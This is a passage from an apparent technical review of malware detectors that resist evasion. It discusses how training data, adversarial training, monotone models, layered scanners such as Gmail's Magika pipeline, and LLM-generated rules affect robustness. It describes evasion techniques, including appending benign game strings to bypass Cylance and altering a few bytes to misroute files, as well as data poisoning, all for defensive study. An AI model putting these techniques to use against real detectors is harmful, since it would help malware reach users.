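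For a security team, the more serious difficulty, which ADAPT also faces, is that attackers can write unlabelled files too. Carmon and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the unlabelled data. In the worked example, an attacker who knew the weights of the one-sample detector could make it mislabel nearly all of the 24 unlabelled samples. Unlabelled data reduce the need for analysts, but the team still has to decide which sources to trust.

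### More data can reduce ordinary accuracy

Under some conditions, a larger training set can make a detector worse. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, studied models that learn from the worst alteration an attacker could make to each training sample. They measured how these models perform on unaltered samples, using a two-class data model similar to Schmidt and colleagues'.

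The effect of more training data depends on how the attacker's strength, ε, compares with the signal μ, the distance of each class centre from zero. When the attacker is weak, more data always help. When ε is slightly smaller than μ, performance can improve, get worse and then improve again as the training set grows. When ε is at least as large as μ, more data eventually make performance steadily worse.

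With a single feature, training in this model keeps the feature only if its average over the training samples, after reversing the signs of one class, is further than ε from zero. Otherwise, training sets its weight to zero, because an attacker could cancel its contribution. If the signal is 1, the noise is 2 and an attacker can shift the feature by ε = 1.5, then with four samples there is a 31 percent chance that random variation pushes the average above 1.5 and the model keeps the feature. With 100 samples, the chance is below 1 percent. Training on more data therefore rejects the unsafe feature more reliably, but the model loses information that would have helped with ordinary samples.

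This does not show that more data make evasion easier, because the loss is in ordinary accuracy and abandoning such a feature is the right response to an attacker that strong. Min and colleagues also measured performance mainly by average score instead of the share of correct answers, although they proved a similar result for actual errors in a simplified two-dimensional problem. Teams that train a detector on adversarial examples therefore have reason to recheck ordinary detection after adding data.

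### More of the same data can strengthen a shortcut

A detector can also learn a misleading rule that more data of the same kind would only strengthen. Suppose a string from a popular game occurs in 1,000 benign training files and no malicious ones. A simple detector adds one to each count, so that neither is zero, and compares them. If the classes are equally large, the string counts as 1,001-to-1 evidence that a file is benign. Doubling the data with more of the same kind raises the ratio to 2,001 to 1. Adding 100 malicious files with the string to the original data instead lowers it to 1,001 to 101, or about 10 to 1.

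The Cylance antivirus product had a weakness of this kind, despite a very large training set. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the company trained its model on about a billion files and examined some 4 million features. The model scored files from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most benign). Researchers at Skylight Cyber added strings from an online game to malware, which raised the score of the WannaCry ransomware from −1,000 to 545 and that of Mimikatz, a hacking tool, from −799 to 998.

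The extent of the weakness is disputed. According to the CERT Coordination Center's public notice, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the researchers reported a success rate of 84 percent, while Cylance's own tests gave 50 percent. BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, said the method bypassed one component of the product "in certain circumstances".

The training data may not have been the only cause. Vice reports that Cylance had deliberately whitelisted certain families of programs, including the game, to prevent false alarms. The CERT Coordination Center also mentions unusual design choices that gave the model a whitelisting function. Cylance's chief scientist told Vice that the model learns the attributes of good files and may have overestimated how good they were. The case shows that a billion files did not prevent the shortcut, but it does not show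 that more files created or strengthened it.

BlackBerry's repair added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when some features carry too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It did not rely on more data. The CERT Coordination Center expected the repair to stop the published method but thought the remaining features would almost certainly allow others. It based that judgement on neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and knew of no public evidence on whether files are equally easy to manipulate. Removing the shortcut could also bring back false alarms. One of the Skylight researchers pointed out that the product favoured games because it had been raising false alarms about them.

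## What do experiments show when data are withheld from detectors?

Keeping disguised malware out of a detector's training data can make the detector much easier to evade, but some detectors gain little from including it. Herzog and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing both policies on their 224,965 Android apps. The effect of the number of training samples alone is less clear.

### Retraining with and without disguised malware

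Each detector first trained on apps from 2021. Each month from January 2022, it scored that month's new apps, and the researchers supplied labels for the 400 it was least certain about. The detector then retrained using those labels, a procedure called *active learning*. The results cover the 30-month test period, when about one app in ten was malware.

The simulated attacker inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malware app. The attacker knew the current detector completely and at each step added the piece that lowered the malware score most. The researchers calculated how each piece would change an app's features instead of building the altered apps.

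In one test, the attacker disguised the malware that the detector had caught each month, but the detector retrained on the original versions and never on the disguised ones. In another test, the attacker disguised every malicious app, and the disguised versions replaced the originals among the apps available for labelling. The analysts were assumed to recognise them all as malware.

The table shows seven of the detectors. DRMD learns by trial and error from rewards for correct decisions, DeepDrebin is an ordinary neural network, and Drebin is a linear model. RAMDA is a neural network designed to resist evasion. The text-encoder network is the researchers' own detector without a fixed list of strings.

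| Detector | Attack success, disguised apps kept out | Attack success, disguised apps let in | F1 without an attacker | F1 under attack, kept out | F1 under attack, let in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-encoder network | 96.5% | 24.5% | 48.1% | 2.3% | 36.7% |
| DRMD | 100% | 26.0% | 43.6% | 0% | 32.3% |
| RAMDA | 64.4% | 36.2% | 36.3% | 15.2% | 25.2% |
| DeepDrebin | 100% | 55.4% | 37.5% | 0% | 17.4% |
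| Random forest | 100% | 79.6% | 38.3% | 0% | 7.5% |
| TIF (neural network) | 100% | 96.7% | 39.6% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Drebin | 100% | 100% | 30.5% | 0% | 0% |

When the detector DRMD was retrained only on undisguised apps, the attacker managed to disguise all the malware that DRMD had caught. When the disguised apps were available for retraining, only about a quarter got through. Monthly retraining on ordinary malware gave little protection even against a much weaker attacker, who knew nothing about the detector and inserted random pieces of code, but still got 49 percent of the detected malware past DRMD.

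No detector in the table regained the F1 score it had without an attacker. Of the 13 tested detectors that this attack could affect, nine scored less than half their normal F1 even when the disguised apps were allowed into the training data. The attack never evaded, in either test, the detectors designed so that added content cannot lower the malware score. Because 9.5 percent of the test apps were malware, a detector that flagged every app would have scored about 17 percent, so DeepDrebin's 17.4 percent is not evidence of a partial recovery.

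The two attack success rates also use different averages. With the disguised apps kept out, the researchers averaged the monthly rates. With the disguised apps let in, some detectors caught only a handful of malicious apps a month, so the researchers divided all the evasions by all the detections over the whole period. If 20 of 100 detected apps get through in one month and 2 of 2 get through in the next, the monthly average is 60 percent, but the pooled rate is about 22 percent (22 of 102).

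This difference cannot explain the results for DRMD or DeepDrebin. If the monthly average is 100 percent, practically everything got through every month, so the pooled rate would also have been 100 percent. The averaging could partly explain RAMDA's fall from 64.4 to 36.2 percent.

### Why some detectors gained more than others

Herzog and colleagues did not test why the gains varied so much, but it may be partly because of how each detector updates. DRMD trains on the newest 5,000 labels, and the text-encoder network updates each month on only the 400 new labels. DeepDrebin retrains on all its labels, including those of the undisguised malware from 2021, so disguised apps make up a smaller share of its training data. If this is the explanation, the benefit carries a risk, because a poisoner who got wrong labels into the newest batch would also have more influence on DRMD than on DeepDrebin.

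Drebin probably failed for a simpler reason. It is a linear model, so an attacker who can see its weights after retraining can again add enough benign features to cancel the malicious ones.

Retraining can help only if disguised apps reach the analysts, so the researchers tried a second attacker. This attacker kept adding code until the detector was confident enough in its wrong answer that the app was unlikely to be among the 400 sent to analysts. The attacker used the previous six months to estimate how much confidence was needed.

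Avoiding the analysts did not consistently help the attacker. The success rate rose from 82.9 to 90.9 percent against HCC, another neural network, but fell from 26.0 to 20.7 percent against DRMD and from 55.4 to 49.5 percent against DeepDrebin. Against the text-encoder network it stayed at 24.5 percent, although that detector's F1 score fell from 36.7 to 30.3 percent.

These experiments changed the content of the training data but not its amount, since the detectors received 400 labels a month whether or not the disguised apps were included. The test was also extreme. Real attackers do not disguise every malicious app in the same way, and a real filter would remove only some of the disguised apps, along with other files. The researchers also assumed that every label was correct, which is hard to guarantee for files designed to look harmless.

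### Resistance can fade between updates

*REPLICANT*, a study by an overlapping group of researchers, supports the finding with a different attack on the same collection of apps. Its attacker is a program that learns by trial and error which pieces of code to insert. The researchers first hardened detectors by training them on malware the program had disguised, then compared ways of keeping the detectors up to date over three years. The table gives attack success rates for an attacker with full knowledge of the original detector.

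| Training | Average F1 over three years | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| First year's apps only | 26.7% | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates on ordinary apps | 49.8% | 98.2% |
| Hardened once, no updates | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Hardened once, then monthly updates on ordinary apps | 47.9% | 19.4% |
| Hardened, then monthly updates on ordinary and newly disguised apps | 49.0% | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates nearly doubled the F1 score of the original detectors but barely affected evasion. In hardened detectors, they removed some of the protection, raising the attack success rate from 0.1 to 19.4 percent. Adding newly disguised malware to each update prevented almost all of this increase without lowering F1.

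The disguised apps were added to the 400 ordinary ones, so the detectors in the last row had more data as well as different data. The attacker's tactics also stayed fixed, so the 0.1 and 0.6 percent figures are probably too optimistic. In a separate test, attackers who trained directly against the hardened detectors got 9.9 percent of the malware through.

To test what happens when a detector never encounters some kinds of disguise, the researchers also hardened detectors using only half of the available pieces of code. Attackers limited to the same half got 8.7 percent of malware past these detectors, but attackers who could use all the pieces got 91.3 percent through. The comparable figure for detectors hardened with the full set was 9.9 percent, as reported above. A team whose restrictions removed whole types of disguise could therefore lose most of the protection, even if it kept many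 examples of disguised malware.

### How many labels have to be correct?

Disguised samples help only if enough of them are labelled correctly. In the same experiment in which mislabelled files acted as poison, Košťál and Jureček measured how many wrong labels it takes to turn the benefit into harm. They write τ for the share of the added disguised files that were labelled benign.

Their baseline detectors trained on no disguised files, so they show the effect of a restriction that removes every such file. On the collection of 17 malware families, the baseline detector missed 26.1 percent of the disguised test files. Detectors that did train on disguised files missed fewer at nearly every amount of disguised malware tested when all the labels were correct or 10 percent were wrong, but including those files began to do harm when 20 percent of the labels were wrong.

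Excluding the disguised files was therefore better than including them with many wrong labels, but worse than including them with mostly correct labels. Including them with correct labels also had almost no effect on accuracy for ordinary files, where the F1 score stayed at about 0.996 even when disguised malware made up a fifth of the training data.

The threshold was higher on the second, more varied collection, which has 33,596 disguised files from 14 types of malware. Adding disguised files still helped when 20 percent of their labels were wrong, and adding certain amounts helped even when 30 percent were wrong. This may be because the baseline detector missed most disguised files, so a few correct examples could easily improve it.

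No single threshold will apply to every vendor, but the experiment gives a way to think about labelling. An attacker normally designs a disguise to fool one detector. If the vendor assigns labels with a different detector, τ is the share of successful disguises that also fool the labelling detector. This share can be very high or very low.

Several of the disguising tools were designed to evade EMBER, an older detector. EMBER recognised 18,750 of the original files in the first collection as malware, but missed 98.4 percent of them once they were disguised. A vendor relying on EMBER's labels would have been far above the threshold. But Košťál and Jureček also cite earlier tests in which a tool that evaded EMBER 53.8 percent of the time evaded commercial antivirus products only 2.3 percent of the time on average. Labels from those products would probably have been accurate enough to make that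 tool's output useful for training.

The attacker could try to fool the labelling products directly. In another test they cite, a tool called MalwareTotal evaded two commercial products more than 90 percent of the time. A vendor that took its labels from either product would train on mostly wrong labels for the attacker's files.

The experiment provides limited evidence about withholding data, for two reasons. The researchers removed some existing files to keep the two classes balanced, so each detector lost some ordinary examples as it gained disguised ones. The same tools also disguised the training and test files, and correctly labelled files might protect much less against a new tool, as *REPLICANT*'s result for missing types of disguise suggests.

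### Leaving out malware that other defences catch

Removing malware from the training data does not always make evasion easier. In *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) removed almost a quarter of the malware, and the resulting system was harder to evade.

When a product checks files against signatures first, its model classifies only the files that no signature has caught, but developers normally train it on all files. Ponte and colleagues tested whether the model needs to be trained on the files that signatures already cover. The signatures in their study were hand-written rules that describe byte patterns found in known malware and the conditions for raising an alarm.

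The researchers collected about 2,700 rules from public sources and applied them to a set of Windows programs. The rules caught 16,329 malicious training files, or 24 percent of the malware. The researchers removed these files from the training data, along with known Windows system files, which could be identified automatically from a list of safe files. They then trained two kinds of model: boosted decision trees and a support vector machine, which separates malicious from safe files with a smooth boundary. For each kind, they compared a model trained on all the data with a system that combined the rules, the list of safe files and a model trained on the remaining data.

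At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the boosted-tree system detected about as much ordinary malware from the same period as the training data as the model trained on all the data did. It detected more than that model on malware collected three months later. The support vector machine gave similar results at a slightly higher false positive rate.

The researchers tested evasion by running an automated attack on 700 malicious files, which copies sections of legitimate programs into the malware. They varied the number of available sections from 10 to 50 and took them either from Windows 10 or from a public collection of software. The combined systems generally resisted the attack better than the models trained on all the data.

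The rules continued to protect the part of the data that the model had not seen, because the attack could add content to a malicious file but could not remove the byte patterns that the rules match. If the original file triggered a rule, the disguised version did too, regardless of how the added content affected the model's output.

Adding more content sometimes made the disguise worse. When the attack could choose from 30 or 50 sections of the public software, some came from a telemetry program, which reports usage data to its developer. This program contains patterns that also occur in malware, so the relevant rule has an exception for it. The copied fragments kept these patterns but no longer met the exception's conditions, so the rule flagged the disguised malware. Choosing only programs that the rules considered safe would not have prevented this, because the rules considered the complete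 telemetry program safe.

The experiment shows that a team can leave a large group of malicious files out of training without making the whole system easier to evade, provided another component still catches those files when they are disguised. It does not establish that removing the files improved the model, because the researchers did not test a model trained on all the files and protected by the same rules. The rules could account for the entire improvement, and the smaller training set could even have reduced it slightly.

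That condition may fail against other attacks. An attacker who compressed or rewrote the malware could destroy the patterns the rules depend on, and the file would then reach a model that had not trained on the original version. Ponte and colleagues tested only attacks that insert content. Their rules also came from public collections, and some may have been written after the 2022 test files appeared. If so, the tests overstated how well the system would handle later malware.

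The rules also caused false alarms that the model could not correct. They flagged 0.96 percent of the benign files in the first test set and 0.89 percent in the later one. Some of these were legitimate installers, and others were borderline programs that a few antivirus engines also flagged. A rule either matches a file or does not, so it has no threshold that could be raised to reduce false alarms. For the company that opens a million harmless files a day, the 0.96 percent rate would mean 9,600 false alarms a day, whatever the model's threshold. Removing the least accurate rules might lower this figure, but the researchers kept them all because choosing rules by their performance on the training data could have given the combined system an unfair advantage.

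### Does the number of samples matter by itself?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of having fewer samples. A clean test would train the same detector on random subsets of different sizes from one collection, set every version to the same false positive rate and let an attacker adapt to each. Random subsets would keep roughly the same mixture of files, so any difference in evasion would come mainly from the number of samples.

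Some related malware experiments were designed to answer different questions. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Kozák and Jureček, 2025) reports that a detector trained on 2,000 Windows files caught 62.4 percent of malware at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Detectors trained on 30,000 files caught between 84 and 86 percent of the malware in the same test set, even though a tenth of their training files were adversarial examples. This suggests that 2,000 files were too few for ordinary detection. However, the researchers were not testing the effect of training set size, and these figures do not measure evasion.

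*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) measured evasion while varying the amount of training data available to the attacker. The attacker trained substitute models, designed disguises that evaded them, and then tried those disguises on the real detector. More data for the substitutes did not consistently help. On one dataset, the attack worked best with a quarter of the data. On another, evasion fell as the share of data rose from 25 to 75 percent, then increased again when the attacker used all of it. The detector's own training set did not vary, so the experiment cannot show how much restricting it would increase evasion.

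Image recognition offers better evidence about the quantity of data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) compares networks trained on subsets of different sizes. It measures certified robust accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly and would provably still classify correctly after any small change. More images raised this share, but each doubling helped less than the one before. Longer training on the same images also brought diminishing gains, so extra computation did not fully replace extra data. In the tests with the largest collections, every network passed through its training set the same number of times, so networks with more images also received more computation.

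*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) varies the size of the training set, from 5 million to 100 million, and the size of the model to find the best balance for a given computing budget. According to a later summary in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), resistance to attack improved as both grew but levelled off near 90 percent accuracy, partly because people could no longer recognise the original subject in some of the altered images.

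Zimmerli and colleagues compared 36 existing image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested them with altered colours, overlaid shapes, artistic versions of objects and other distortions. At first sight, ten times as much training data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2 percentage points. But models with more data also tended to be larger, and larger models were harder to fool. When the researchers separated the two effects, they obtained

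attack success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters),

where the rate is in percent and the parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts during training. According to this formula, ten times as many images lower the rate by only 0.46 points if the size of the model stays the same. Even the step from 1.2 million images to 22 billion would lower it by just 2 points.

Data may still matter despite the small effect, because the models also differed in design and image quality, and a formula fitted to 36 models cannot fully separate those influences. Within the CLIP family, models trained on larger collections were almost always harder to fool than models of the same design trained on smaller ones. Careful selection could also make up for a smaller collection. The most resistant model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million selected images, while two models that were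 nearly as resistant were trained on about 155 times as many.

These image collections are also far larger than many groups of related malware. Their diminishing returns from additional data fit the calculation based on Schmidt and colleagues' model, in which losing samples did the most harm where samples were already scarce. If malware detectors behave similarly, removing a few files from a rare family could do more harm than removing thousands from a common one.

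## How can a detector resist evasion without trusting outside data?

A team can replace much of the protection that outside samples of disguised malware would give. It can disguise its own malware and train the detector on it, choose a model that attackers cannot fool by adding content to a file, combine several kinds of detector, or use a general language model that needs few security samples. All four methods still depend on some labelled files from outside, and attackers can still find ways to evade each one.

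### Disguises the team makes itself

*Adversarial training* means training a detector on correctly labelled adversarial examples so that it learns to catch them. A team can make these examples itself, rather than accept them from outsiders, by disguising malware it has already identified. Each disguised file keeps its malicious label, so nobody has to classify it again.

In mathematical terms, the team looks for the detector settings φ that give

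min over φ of the average of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f_φ(x′), y) ],

where x is a training file, y is its label, Δ(x) is the set of disguises that keep the file working, and L measures how wrong the detector's answer is. The inner step finds the disguise that the current detector handles worst, and the outer step adjusts the detector to handle it better. Nobody can search every possible disguise, so the team uses an attack program to find harmful ones. The protection then depends on which disguises that program happens to find.

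*REPLICANT* compares two such programs on seven Android detectors. The greedy one always inserts the piece of harmless code that lowers the malware score most, so it keeps finding much the same disguises. The other is the learning program from the previous section, which earns a reward whenever an insertion lowers the score. The researchers hardened each detector over 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new copy of the learning program against the current detector and added every successful disguise it produced while learning to the detector's training data. Successes became rarer as the detectors improved, so the researchers doubled the program's training every five rounds.

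Detectors trained on the greedy program's disguises still missed 35.6 percent of malware from the greedy attacker and 62.4 percent from the learning attacker. Training on the more varied disguises reduced these rates to 16.3 and 9.9 percent. But variety did not help the neural network HCC against the greedy attacker, which evaded it 51.2 percent of the time after training on the varied disguises and 46.6 percent after training on the greedy program's.

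Hardening also made the detectors worse at first on ordinary apps. Their average F1 score in the first month of testing was 80.4 percent without hardening, 77.3 percent after greedy training and 74.8 percent after varied training. Over three years without updates, the order reversed, with averages of 26.7 percent without hardening, 27.8 percent after greedy training and 29.5 percent after varied training. The researchers suggest that the artificial variants helped most detectors recognise malware that had changed since training.

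### Does protection carry over to other attacks?

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) tested which conditions make adversarial training work. They varied the type of model, the features, the amount of disguised malware and the attack that produced it. Two of their attacks, PGD and JSMA, change an app's features directly, without checking that a working app could have those features. PGD usually changes the malware score more than JSMA does. The other two, PK-Greedy and EvadeDroid, produce realistic disguises. EvadeDroid tries random pieces of code and keeps those that lower the score.

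The table shows how often detectors resisted the two realistic attacks after training on different disguises. All of them used the Drebin features.

| Disguises used in training | Neural network against PK-Greedy | Neural network against EvadeDroid | Linear model against PK-Greedy | Linear model against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PK-Greedy | 63.6% | 0.3% | 9.7% | 0.6% |
| JSMA | 59.3% | 48.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
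| PGD | 32.6% | 27.6% | 46.1% | 49.0% |

Training the neural network on realistic disguises from a greedy attack protected it against that attack but gave it almost no protection against EvadeDroid. Training it on unrealistic JSMA disguises protected it against both attacks. A disguise can therefore be useful in training without being a working program, so the method needs much less computation.

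The linear model gained substantially only from PGD, and its F1 score on ordinary apps fell from 86.1 to 72.6 percent. The neural network's score did not fall with any of the three. A linear model has one weight per feature, so correcting its answer for one disguise can undo an earlier correction, whereas a neural network can treat the same feature differently in different files. But the choice of training examples matters for linear models too. In *REPLICANT*, greedy training left the linear model almost completely exposed, while varied training cut the learning attacker's success rate to 9.8 percent but lowered the first-month F1 score by eight points.

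Bostani and colleagues also warn against crediting adversarial training with resistance that a detector already had. They measure the gain as

(R_h − R_v) / (100 − R_v) × 100,

where R_v and R_h are the percentages of attacks that the detector resists before and after hardening. A detector that improves from 60 to 80 percent has gained half of what was available. One that improves from 0 to 20 percent has gained only a fifth, although both rose by 20 points.

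Detectors built to cope with drift show the same lack of carry-over. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studied AdvDA, which converts Windows programs into images and learns each month from a fixed set of older files plus 500 new ones. The paper tested AdvDA against two attacks, PGD and MalGuise. PGD slightly alters every pixel of the image. MalGuise alters the program itself, rerouting some of its internal calls through added code while keeping its function. The table shows averages over five months and three false positive rates, from 0.5 to 2 percent.

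| Training | PGD success (large changes) | MalGuise success | Detection rate, ordinary malware | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguises | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| PGD, small changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| PGD, large changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
| MalGuise, new malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| MalGuise, old and new malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

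Training against one attack gave little or no protection against the other. Even within PGD, training on small changes cut the success rate of equally small changes to 3.2 percent but left the detector open to larger ones. The failures against PGD matter less in practice than they appear to in the table, because an attacker must send a working program, and nobody has shown that the altered images correspond to one. MalGuise is the more realistic test. Disguising only the new malware, which takes less work, cut that attack's success by more than half with almost no loss in ordinary detection.

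When Li and colleagues also disguised the old malware, each update took 77 times as long and the detection rate fell by more than half. They replaced the old malware with the disguised versions, so the detector no longer trained on the originals. *REPLICANT* avoids that loss by adding disguised copies alongside the originals.

All this supports the main objection to adversarial training, that it covers only the attacks a team thinks of. *REPLICANT*'s hardened detectors lost most of their protection when attackers could use pieces of code that were not in the training data. A team that trains on its own disguised samples therefore needs several quite different ways of making them, and has to add new ones as attackers change.

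A second objection is that adversarial training may help poisoners. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found that it can make image classifiers more vulnerable to backdoors. One plausible reason is that it teaches a model to ignore patterns that an attacker can easily alter and to rely more on those that seem stable, as a planted pattern may. In malware detection, adversarial training could either strengthen or weaken a backdoor. It should weaken the backdoor if the team's disguises happen to include the planted pattern, because the model then trains on correctly labeled malware that carries the pattern. *REPLICANT* and Li and colleagues measured only evasion, so their results do not show which effect to expect.

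### A score that added content cannot lower

Attackers mostly disguise malware by adding harmless content. In a *monotone detector*, adding content to a sample can never lower its maliciousness score. This protection comes from the detector's structure, so it needs no training examples of disguised malware.

The simplest such detector is a linear model with no negative weights. Adding a feature can only raise the score or leave it unchanged, so an attacker cannot offset a malicious string by adding harmless ones. Neural networks are harder to constrain. When Herzog and colleagues forbade negative weights only in the last layer of DeepDrebin, the greedy attack still evaded it every time, because added features could lower the values reaching that layer.

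Their own monotone detector, MalSets, gets round this by taking maximums. It turns each text string in an app into a list of 200 numbers, none of them negative. For each of the 200 positions, it keeps only the largest number that any string produced. The score is a weighted sum of those maximums, with no negative weights. If S is the app's set of strings and φ(s) is the list for string s, then

r(S) = max over s in S of φ(s), position by position,

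f(S) = w · r(S) + b, with every weight in w at least zero.

If an attacker adds a set of strings o, each maximum either stays the same or rises. So r(S ∪ o) ≥ r(S) at every position, and therefore f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S).

In a version with two positions, weights of 3 and 2, and no constant b, an app might contain one string with the numbers (0.9, 0.1) and another with (0.2, 0.7). The maximums for the two positions are 0.9 and 0.7, so the score is 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.7 = 4.1. If the attacker adds 100 strings from a game, each with the numbers (0.1, 0.3), the maximums do not change and the score is still 4.1. In an ordinary linear model that gave each game string a weight of −0.05, the same addition would lower the score by 5.

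None of the five attacks that Herzog and colleagues tried ever evaded MalSets or the other fully monotone detectors. This result follows from the proof for this kind of attack, so the experiments mainly confirm that the software works as intended.

### The price of ignoring harmless features

A monotone detector cannot lower an app's malware score because of a feature the app has. Suppose a flashlight app and a piece of spyware both request access to text messages, but only the flashlight app has a well-known advertising library that malware rarely uses. An ordinary detector can use the library to tell them apart, but a monotone one must score the flashlight app at least as high as it would without the library.

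Incer and colleagues (2018) trained monotone decision trees on Windows programs and, according to Herzog and colleagues, reported that the detection rate dropped by about 13 percent. They called this the "cost of security". Herzog and colleagues measured the loss for four kinds of Android detector, using F1 scores over the 30-month test period with no attacker.

| Type of detector | Unconstrained | Monotone |
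|---|---|---|
| Linear model (Drebin) | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| Text-encoder network (MalSets is the monotone version) | 48.1% | 38.4% |

The monotone decision trees, which follow Incer and colleagues' design, lost more than a third of their F1 score here. This loss is hard to compare with the original 13 percent, which is for a different measure and operating system.

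MalSets lost about a fifth, the smallest share of the four, and finished slightly ahead of the unconstrained DeepDrebin. This is partly because it uses every string in an app. With a fixed list of 10,000 strings, moving all the listed features into a harmless app would force a monotone detector to score that app at least as high for 32 percent of malware. This fell to 3 percent when every string was available.

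Whether MalSets is worth using depends on how often attackers disguise their malware. If they never do, a team loses almost ten points and gains nothing. When the simulated attacker disguised every malicious app, the unconstrained network scored 36.7 percent even with the disguised apps in its retraining data, while MalSets stayed at 38.4 percent. MalSets does not need those apps, so it would most benefit a team that restricts its training data.

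### What a monotone detector leaves open

The proof covers only attacks that add content. An attacker can still lower the score by encrypting part of a program or rewriting it to remove suspicious strings, but Herzog and colleagues left such attacks out. They describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem, so monotone detectors at least push attackers towards a harder task. Many detectors also use features that do not behave like a set of strings, such as a file's size or the frequency of each byte. Adding content raises some byte frequencies and lowers others, so the proof does not apply directly to these features.

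Monotone detectors can also learn from poisoned data. Herzog and colleagues point out that an attacker could add malicious features to harmless apps. If analysts correctly label those apps benign, the detector learns that the features are weak evidence and gives real malware lower scores.

Poisoning should not, however, be able to plant a backdoor that works by adding a pattern of strings to malware. The inequality f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S) holds for any weights that training can produce, including weights learned from poisoned data, so adding the pattern can never lower the score. Herzog and colleagues did not test this, and the inequality would not stop poison that weakens the detector in general. But a team could use a monotone detector to guard against both additive evasion and additive backdoors without having to recognise either kind of sample.

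### Several layers, and the step that connects them

Different detectors have different weaknesses, so a product can run several. Suppose three detectors each miss 10 percent of disguised malware, their misses are independent, and the product blocks any file that any of them flags. Only 0.1 percent of the disguised malware then gets past all three. But false alarms add up, so if each detector wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless files, the product wrongly flags almost 0.3 percent.

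Li and colleagues propose a design of this kind, with one model trained against PGD and another against MalGuise, but they have not built it. Ponte and colleagues' combination of hand-written rules with a model, described in the previous section, is a tested example.

Real detectors' mistakes are rarely independent, as with the AndroVenom apps. If every layer is trained on the same repository, one batch of poisoned data can weaken them all. Layers therefore help most when they use different evidence and training data.

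The connections between layers can also fail. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) examines how Gmail scans attachments. Running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow, so Gmail first checks for known signatures, then identifies the file's type and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDF documents or Windows programs. Gmail identifies file types partly with Magika, a neural network that Google has also released publicly.

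Magika had made this system better at finding ordinary malware. According to Google, it let specialised scanners examine 11 percent more files. But it reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end, and its designers had not built it to resist attack. Nasr and colleagues altered bytes that do not affect how a file works, such as those in comments. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify 90 percent of files across seven common types.

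A misidentified file goes to the wrong scanner. Suppose the right scanner catches 95 percent of malicious files and the wrong ones catch none. If an attacker can misdirect 90 percent of malicious files, then 90.5 percent get through, and making the right scanner perfect would only reduce that to 90 percent.

With Google's permission, the researchers sent one altered malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, and it arrived. They had chosen this file because popular antivirus products did not detect it. They also had to remove its file extension, which Gmail checks separately, and a recipient may be less likely to open a file without one. The test shows that the whole system could fail, but it is weak evidence of how often real attackers would have succeeded.

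The researchers tried giving the private version of Magika different random settings, a different design or different parts of each file to read, but attackers could overcome these changes by training many substitute models to practise on. They also tried adversarial training, which reduced accuracy from 99 percent to 97 percent when the model was trained to withstand changes to 10 bytes, and to below 90 percent for 15 bytes. Attackers could still succeed by changing more bytes than the training had covered.

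The eventual solution was a private version of Magika that scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before reading them. It uses only one round of a standard encryption method, because more rounds would hide the patterns that the model needs. An attacker who experiments on the public version can no longer predict how a changed byte will affect the private one. Even a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 percent of the time. The scrambling added less than a microsecond per file, and Google now uses this version in Gmail. The defense required no samples of real attacks, but it would not stop someone who obtained the private model or could test very large numbers of files against it.

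### A language model that already knows what malware does

A conventional detector learns about malware only from labelled files. A large language model may need far fewer of these files, because its training text already includes a great deal about software and attacks. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to analyse reports of what Windows programs did when run in an isolated environment. The reports list events such as new processes, changed files and altered system settings.

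The model was not good enough to use alone. In a test on 500 malicious and 500 benign reports, it caught 96.2 percent of the malware but also flagged 8.8 percent of the benign programs. At that rate, a company that opens a million harmless files a day would get 88,000 false alarms daily. In the test, the model flagged one harmless program because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings.

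Saul and colleagues therefore had the model write rules, which they could check against real files. They gave it reports on 4,307 malicious programs from one month, and it produced 13,998 rules describing suspicious behaviour. They kept the 8,648 that worked properly and matched none of the 7,006 benign programs from the same month. They rejected a rule about proxy settings, for example, because it matched 158 of the benign programs. They then grouped similar rules so that versions of the same rule would not count as separate evidence.

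Trident classifies a program by majority vote among a set of rules, ordinary decision trees that examine the file without running it, and a language model. The rules label a program malicious if more than six groups match, benign if none do, and uncertain otherwise. To save money, Trident uses the language model only when the rules and the decision trees disagree. The researchers prepared the system with one month of data and tested it on the following 12 months.

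| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, trained once | 93.6% | 0.10% | 96.6% |
| Decision trees, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 97.8% |
| Rules, with the language model for uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% | 96.6% |
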